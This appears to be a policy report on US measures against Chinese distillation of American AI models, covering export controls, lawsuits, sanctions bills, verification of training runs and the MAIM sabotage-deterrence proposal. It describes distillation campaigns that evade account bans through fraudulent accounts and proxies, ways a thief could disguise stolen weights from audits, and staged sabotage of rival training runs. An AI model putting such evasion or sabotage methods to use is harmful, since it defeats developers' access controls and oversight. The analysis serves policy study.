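### Whether access is an export

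BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud providers have relied on these opinions since. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to Fable, whose users send a question and receive an answer but never see the weights, architecture or code.

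The department could reply that distillation makes access to a model equivalent to a release. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reconstructing source code from compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly do this, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled software. It is hard to see why laborious reconstruction should make access to a model a controlled release when it doesn't do so for compiled software. The comparison is persuasive for an ordinary customer and less so for a laboratory that collects sixteen million answers, but the June letter did not distinguish between them and applied from the first question.

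Export controls could also apply to a model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so a missile guidance design would qualify even if a model wrote it. Just Security argues that the model's developer would then normally be the exporter, and could be liable even if a user had tricked the model. However, experts can take hours to decide whether one document falls under the rules, and a model cannot reliably determine a user's location or citizenship. This approach would also miss most distillation, because a Chinese laboratory can train on answers that no export list covers, such as Claude's bug fix for a shopping website.

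Congress could settle part of the argument. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. It would let BIS regulate remote access to items already subject to its rules. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, much as WilmerHale did for rented chips. The act would not by itself require a licence to use Claude, because BIS would also have to establish that the model is a controlled item. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria in a temporary category of the control list, so that developers would know in advance which models were affected.

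Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the restriction a week later, before any court had ruled on the question.

### What the shutdown stopped

The shutdown must have prevented new distillation of Fable 5 for about eighteen days, since nobody could use it, but it also cut off a huge number of legitimate users. Uren reports that Anthropic linked more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to Alibaba's spring campaign, and Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. If the model had 200 million users, shutting it down to block 25,000 fraudulent accounts would mean cutting off about 8,000 other users for each one.

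Copiers could still use Anthropic's older models, which remained on sale throughout the shutdown, and the copying campaigns that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba and Moonshot ran from May to July. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the shutdown delayed the copying of Fable but did not prevent it.

A narrower rule could apply only to users in China or working for Chinese companies. It would spare nearly all lawful customers, but Anthropic already refuses to sell to the users it would cover, and the resellers who supply them already lie about who they are. The rule would mainly make Anthropic legally responsible when its checks failed. That would give Anthropic a reason to check more carefully, which would somewhat reduce everyone else's privacy. BIS could pursue resellers in the United States, but most of the grey market is beyond its reach.

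The June order also gave China no reason to respect intellectual property. It treated someone distilling a model the same as an honest customer in Paris, so nobody could keep access by behaving well.

Some European politicians called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such bans push customers towards Chinese models. They cite OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, where Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The ban came in June 2026 and lasted less than three weeks, so most of that rise probably had other causes, such as price. But a foreign bank or ministry choosing a supplier now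 has to consider that it could suddenly lose access to an American model.

### Weights that anyone can download

Within days of the order, Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai may well have chosen the release date or the advertising to exploit Anthropic's trouble, but it must have trained the model well before the letter.

The American government cannot use a licence rule to recall a published open-weight model, because copies may exist in dozens of countries. American export rules also generally exempt published technology and software, partly to protect free speech. To keep an American open-weight model from a rival, the government would have to stop its release, which would also deny it to every lawful researcher and business.

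The same problem can arise when the American developer does not publish its model's weights. If Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 did gain hacking skills from Claude, a licence requirement on Claude today would not remove those skills from copies of GLM-5.3 already downloaded.

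## Lawsuits, sanctions and agreements

Lawsuits, sanctions and agreements are meant to influence whether a rival chooses to copy, while security, monitoring and export controls are designed for a rival that will copy whatever it can.

### Is copying a model theft?

Someone who breaks in and copies unpublished weights has probably taken a trade secret under American law, provided the developer took reasonable steps to protect them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue, and lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage as improper ways to obtain a secret.

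Chinese law can also protect a model. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a company whose camera app used the structure and parameters of Douyin's comic-style filter. The court relied on unfair competition law rather than copyright. A Chinese company accused of using stolen weights could therefore hardly claim that the idea of owning a model was foreign to Chinese law. But this was an ordinary commercial dispute, and a court might act differently if an intelligence service had supplied the weights.

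Outputs are much harder to protect. OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights the company has in the answers they receive. If OpenAI sued a copier for infringing copyright in those answers, it would be claiming rights it had given away, and the text may have no legal author.

A better argument is that the copier wants the secret ability behind the answers, which no single answer reveals. Under the 2016 act, reverse engineering is not an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, so an honest customer may generally study a product to learn how it works. A laboratory that opens thousands of accounts under false names is in a weaker position, because the act counts misrepresentation as an improper means.

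The closest precedent involves Compulife, a company that let anyone get free life insurance quotes online from its database. A hacker working for a competitor collected more than 43 million of them. In 2020 a federal appeals court said that taking so many quotes could be misappropriation even though each one was public, and in 2024 it upheld a finding against the competitor. However, the hacker had rebuilt part of an existing database, whereas a student model does not reproduce its teacher's weights. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a trade-secret claim over distillation is very unlikely to succeed. That still seems right for honest customers, but it is less certain for large campaigns that depend on deception.

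Breach of contract is easier to show, though the contract may bind only a reseller. A court could also reject a claim based on a term that forbids training on a chatbot's answers, on the grounds that the term creates a private version of copyright. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that copied public posts from its site, partly for that reason.

Computer-crime law probably does not apply to a customer who only breaks the terms of service. The US Supreme Court held in 2021 that a person entitled to use a system does not commit the federal crime of exceeding authorised access just by using it for a forbidden purpose. Returning after a ban is riskier, because in 2016 an appeals court ruled against a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its network addresses. A laboratory that moves to new proxies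 when Anthropic closes its accounts is doing something similar.

Taking a model's weights can fairly be called theft, but the word is less accurate for distillation, because training on another model's answers may be lawful in itself. The strongest legal complaint about distillation concerns how the copier got access to the model.

### The double-standard charge

Many commentators mocked Anthropic when it accused three Chinese companies of ripping it off in February 2026. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that in September 2025 Anthropic had settled a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Reddit was also suing Anthropic for collecting users' posts, based partly on Reddit's terms of use.

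The American companies' main legal reply is that learning from other people's work can be lawful. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books the company had bought was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. He also ruled that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. An American developer can therefore distinguish buying a book from lying to obtain a service, but that doesn't excuse the pirated books.

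Developers can also argue that distillation produces a direct competitor. In February 2025 a federal court rejected a fair-use defence by Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on case summaries written by editors at its competitor Thomson Reuters. Ross appealed. The ruling is of limited help to developers because people wrote those summaries, while a court may decide that nobody is the author of Claude's answers. Many writers and illustrators would also say that chatbots compete with them. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in another authors' case in June 2025, but warned that training would often be unlawful if the model's output flooded the market for the originals.

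American companies also train on the output of Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot's licence is permissive, like DeepSeek's, so this is poor evidence that American companies break the same rules.

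Using false accounts is dishonest whatever Anthropic's own record, but that record affects which rule a rival might agree to follow. A rule against training on anyone's work without permission would cause American developers enormous trouble, and Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that Washington meant to enforce it at home. Both countries could more easily accept a rule against using false identities to get around a ban.

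### Whom each penalty can reach

Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, and economic espionage, the charge that failed against Linwei Ding, carries up to fifteen. The act covers conduct abroad if part of the crime took place in the United States. Stealing files from an American server may meet that condition.

Courts can do serious damage to a Chinese company with business abroad. In 2008 engineers from Motorola's Malaysian office joined Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, and took confidential documents and source code with them. Motorola sued in 2017, and in 2020 a jury awarded it about $765 million, which the courts later reduced. An appeals court confirmed in 2024 that American trade-secret law could apply to some of Hytera's sales outside the United States, and in January 2025 Hytera pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy.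 Motorola succeeded partly because Hytera wanted American customers, but almost seventeen years passed between the theft and the plea.

Intelligence officers can also end up in American prisons, but usually only if they travel abroad. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, was arrested in 2018 in Belgium, where he had gone to meet an engineer from GE Aviation. An American court sentenced him to twenty years for trying to steal aircraft-engine secrets, but he returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Losing one officer for six years is unlikely to deter the ministry from pursuing something as valuable as a frontier model.

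The government can also punish companies without a trial. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, requires the president to identify foreign people and companies that knowingly commit or benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security or the economy. He must then impose at least five of twelve penalties on any company he identifies, such as freezing its property or cutting off American loans, unless he decides that a waiver is in the national interest. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that the government consider using this law and the Entity List against distillers. Because the act covers companies that knowingly benefit from theft, it would help against a laboratory that buys conversations from a reseller. But it applies only to trade secrets, and a model's outputs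 may not qualify.

Import bans are poorly suited to AI. The US International Trade Commission can exclude goods made with stolen trade secrets, even when the theft happened abroad, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that this power covers physical articles and not data sent electronically. The commission could therefore stop a robot containing a copied model at the port, but not prevent Americans from downloading the model.

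| Measure | Company with American business, such as Alibaba | Laboratory that sells mainly in China | Ministry or intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Puts assets and customers at risk | Wins a judgment that is hard to collect | Usually fails because of state immunity |
| Prosecution | Can bring large fines | Mainly threatens staff who travel | Mainly threatens officers who travel |
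| Entity List | Cuts off American supplies and worries customers | Cuts off lawful supplies of chips and software | Changes little, since it can buy through others |
| Frozen property | Can be very costly | Has little to freeze, though banks may stay away | Has almost nothing to freeze |
| Import ban | Stops devices but not downloads | Stops devices but not downloads | Has no effect |

Companies like Alibaba are thus the easiest to punish, but punishing them would also hurt the most Americans, including their American shareholders. If a government believed an intelligence service had stolen weights, it could punish the companies that used them, but it would first have to identify those companies.

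### What Washington has done

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House promised to "explore a range of measures" against foreign distillers. The Next Web describes the memorandum as a non-binding policy statement that announced no sanctions. The next day, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to set up partnerships with willing AI companies. The agencies may help the companies vet staff, protect data centres and resist distillation.

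The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a stronger response, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, by 43 votes to none, IAPS reports. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify the foreign companies that extract abilities from closed American models and the networks that sell them accounts. The department would also have to say whether any foreign government agency had given them material help, which would officially answer the question of who directed the campaigns. The department would publish the offenders' names, and the president could freeze their property.

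The bill's broad wording causes problems. In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a version for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction that involves getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that forbid training another model on the outputs. Any foreigner who carries out such an attack, wherever they are based, counts as an "entity of concern". On a plain reading, a French start-up that used its real name and trained a small model on ChatGPT's answers could appear on the same public list as Alibaba.

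The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, objects that terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. It wants Congress to target intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. This would match the strongest part of the legal case against distillers and stop a company from making new conduct sanctionable by changing its terms of service.

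The bill could encourage companies to stop their attacks. The officials who manage the Entity List would have to vote on companies that carried out attacks after the department finished its first assessment. A company that had stopped by then would avoid the vote, though the president could still freeze its property for earlier attacks.

In June the administration held off listing DeepSeek and the other Chinese companies to protect relations with Beijing, but it resumed its threats in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Kratsios had called legitimate distillation vital for open AI development,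 according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate distillation would let the government punish Moonshot without banning the many open-weight models that American companies use.

In mid-October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. A month later, in the student magazine article *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to do so and called for Congress to pass the model-theft bill. The penalties the government imposed that autumn were for other conduct. In October, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and its alleged investor after a conviction for stealing documents, and in November the government listed Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary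 over chips.

A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared on 22 October. It would have NIST agree with industry on a definition of a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one. MeriTalk notes that NIST would have a year to publish the standards after establishing them, but no deadline for establishing them. The bill contains no penalties. Its definition could still be useful, since prosecutors, companies and diplomats use "distillation" for very different conduct.

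The agreement that congressional leaders reached in early December covered three measures on chips. Any of these bills that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers. According to Lau and colleagues, the party plans to investigate the administration's chip exports, so it may well be interested in tougher rules.

### China's threatened countermeasures

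China's commerce ministry has threatened to respond to any such penalties. In July it accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that caused substantive harm to Chinese interests. In September it said it would "resolutely take countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, as translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*.

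The ministry did not say what the countermeasures would be, but the United States has faced Chinese countermeasures recently. In late September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, weapons and electronics. By mid-November each side had suspended its measure for a year. The model-theft bill would apply the same ownership test to distillers, so American officials have reason to expect a similar response.

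### Why deterrence is hard

American penalties are slow. Even if the model-theft bill became law tomorrow, the first vote on listing a company could come 210 days later. A leading closed model may stay ahead of open-weight ones for only about four months, so a company could copy the model, sell a product based on it and move on before officials finished their work. A listing would still hurt the company's later business, so the delay would only weaken the threat.

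Evidence is also a problem. Officials can list a company on the basis of classified intelligence without revealing to the copiers how they were caught. But Beijing can then call the accusation baseless, as it did in September, and other governments have to rely on Washington's claim. Just Security argues that the reports required by the model-theft bill would make more of the evidence public. However, the bill forbids the department to publish a developer's confidential information without permission, and that information may include the most convincing evidence.

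Penalties also hurt the country that imposes them. Besides the extra screening by cloud providers, freezing a laboratory's property would create legal trouble for American companies that have built products on its open-weight models. Nvidia would lose sales. Licensing records show that the Commerce Department had approved 75,000 advanced chips for Alibaba by 11 May, according to Lau and colleagues. Anthropic says Alibaba's distillation campaign was under way then. If Alibaba can get permission to buy American chips while allegedly copying American models, it has little reason to take threats of penalties seriously.

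Just Security defends the president's freedom to decide whether to impose sanctions, because he can offer to withhold them if the copying stops. That works if he uses them to bargain over copying, but the threat protects AI companies very little if he trades it away for a better deal on tariffs, as Beijing may expect. Automatic sanctions would be more believable, but once in force they would give a company no reason to stop. As a compromise, the United States could announce a fixed penalty for copying campaigns that begin after a stated date, and let companies that stop get off the sanctions list. Uren doubts that even this would be enough, because he thinks the United States lacks the leverage to change the Chinese AI industry much.

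Penalties cannot undo what a rival has learned. American regulators have sometimes made companies delete models built with improperly obtained data, as the Federal Trade Commission did with the photo-app company Everalbum in 2021. A court could give the same order to a company within its reach, but the company's engineers would still know any training method they had learned. If a laboratory had already published a distilled model's weights, deleting its own copy would not remove the copies others had downloaded.

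### What the two governments could promise

After President Trump and President Xi met in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. Earlier that month, China's commerce ministry had said it wanted "constructive and professional discussions" with Washington, while rejecting the distillation charges. The talks could therefore cover copying, though neither side is known to have agreed to that.

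The United States and China are very unlikely to make a general promise not to spy on each other's AI. In June, Trump ordered the director of national intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. Neither country will give up this kind of spying. The 2015 promise avoided this problem by covering only theft for commercial advantage, but with model weights it is hard to separate commercial theft from other spying.

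Keeping models away from criminals and terrorists is a more promising subject for an agreement. A gang that obtained the weights of a model that is very good at hacking could attack banks in either country. The two governments could promise to warn each other when stolen weights appear for sale and to arrest sellers on their own territory. Neither would have to admit to any theft of its own, and each would benefit even if the other continued to spy.

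Washington and Beijing could also make a limited bargain over distillation. Beijing could close the transfer stations that operate openly in China and forbid its laboratories to buy conversations obtained through false accounts. In return, Washington could encourage American developers to sell ordinary versions of their models in China, which would answer the ministry's complaint about geographical restrictions. Both sides would find parts of this hard to accept, because American companies would have to trust customers they now exclude and Chinese officials would have to admit that some practices they have defended are wrong.

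American companies could check at least part of such a bargain, because distillation passes through their servers. If Beijing closed the transfer stations, Anthropic and OpenAI should see fewer linked accounts and fewer attempts to extract hidden reasoning. However, better concealment would look like compliance, and China would have to rely on figures from companies it distrusts. An independent body could audit the figures for both sides.

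A promise not to steal weights is much harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. An encrypted copy of the weights looks like any other encrypted file and fits on a few drives. If inspectors found no stolen weights in the buildings they visited, that would prove very little.

Inspectors could instead ask a laboratory to prove that it trained its own model. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check large training runs. The chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they held, and the laboratory would keep a record of the data and code that it used between those points. Inspectors could repeat some stretches of the training and see whether the results matched. If a fraction f of the record were false and they repeated k stretches at random, their chance of finding at least one false stretch would be roughly

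1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a tenth of a training record were false, 50 random checks would have a 99.5 per cent chance of exposing it. But a thief might need to falsify only one stretch in a thousand, where the stolen weights entered the training run, and 50 random checks would find that stretch about 5 per cent of the time. Inspectors might find it from a sudden jump in the weights, unless the thief disguised the jump by changing the weights gradually.

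Inspectors could use the same method to check whether a laboratory had trained on answers from a rival's model, provided they could recognise those answers in the data. But they would also see the laboratory's training methods, which are among the secrets the agreement is supposed to protect, so a sealed computer that both governments trusted might have to do the checking instead. None of this would reveal a stolen model that an intelligence service kept on its own machines and never declared.

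### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a different proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it produce a system able to dominate everyone else. If each side knows this, neither should try to build one. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

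The threatened actions escalate in stages. A state begins by spying on a rival's projects to learn what they are doing and where they are vulnerable. It may then secretly damage a training run, for instance by having an insider or a hacker corrupt the model. If that fails, it can openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre or its power supply, and in the extreme case bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these consequences clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and keep disputes over AI separate from other conflicts. They also want states to keep weights and chips away from terrorists.

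Espionage is therefore stabilising under the proposal. A state that might otherwise assume its rival is building something dangerous has no reason to attack if it can see that the rival is only building a better chatbot.

The proposal's weakness is that spies have imperfect information. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a state watching chips and data centres could miss an advance in algorithms, and that more aggressive spying could itself increase the danger. Suppose one in twenty of the projects a state watches is a real attempt at dominance. Its spies recognise 90 per cent of the real attempts but also raise the alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Only about a third of the alarms would be real, so a state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence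 Is Our Best Option* that deterrence can work without perfect information, and that a project of this size would be hard to hide.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, over software that might become dangerous, and risk war with a nuclear power. A leader might well hesitate until it was too late, and the rival could count on that. In *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis (2025) argues that to make the threat more credible, governments need clearer limits, set early enough for the other side to notice a violation and respond before the project succeeds.

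MAIM would do little to protect ordinary models from copying, because no state would bomb a data centre over a distilled chatbot. For the most dangerous models, it could make respect for intellectual property harder to achieve. A spy who gets far enough into a laboratory's network to judge its progress may also be able to copy its weights, and the laboratory cannot tell in advance which the spy intends to do. Shutting the spy out protects the laboratory's property but leaves the rival state uncertain about a project it fears. Agreed inspections could give the rival some of the reassurance that spying provides without giving it the model, which is a reason to develop them even if they never detect a theft.
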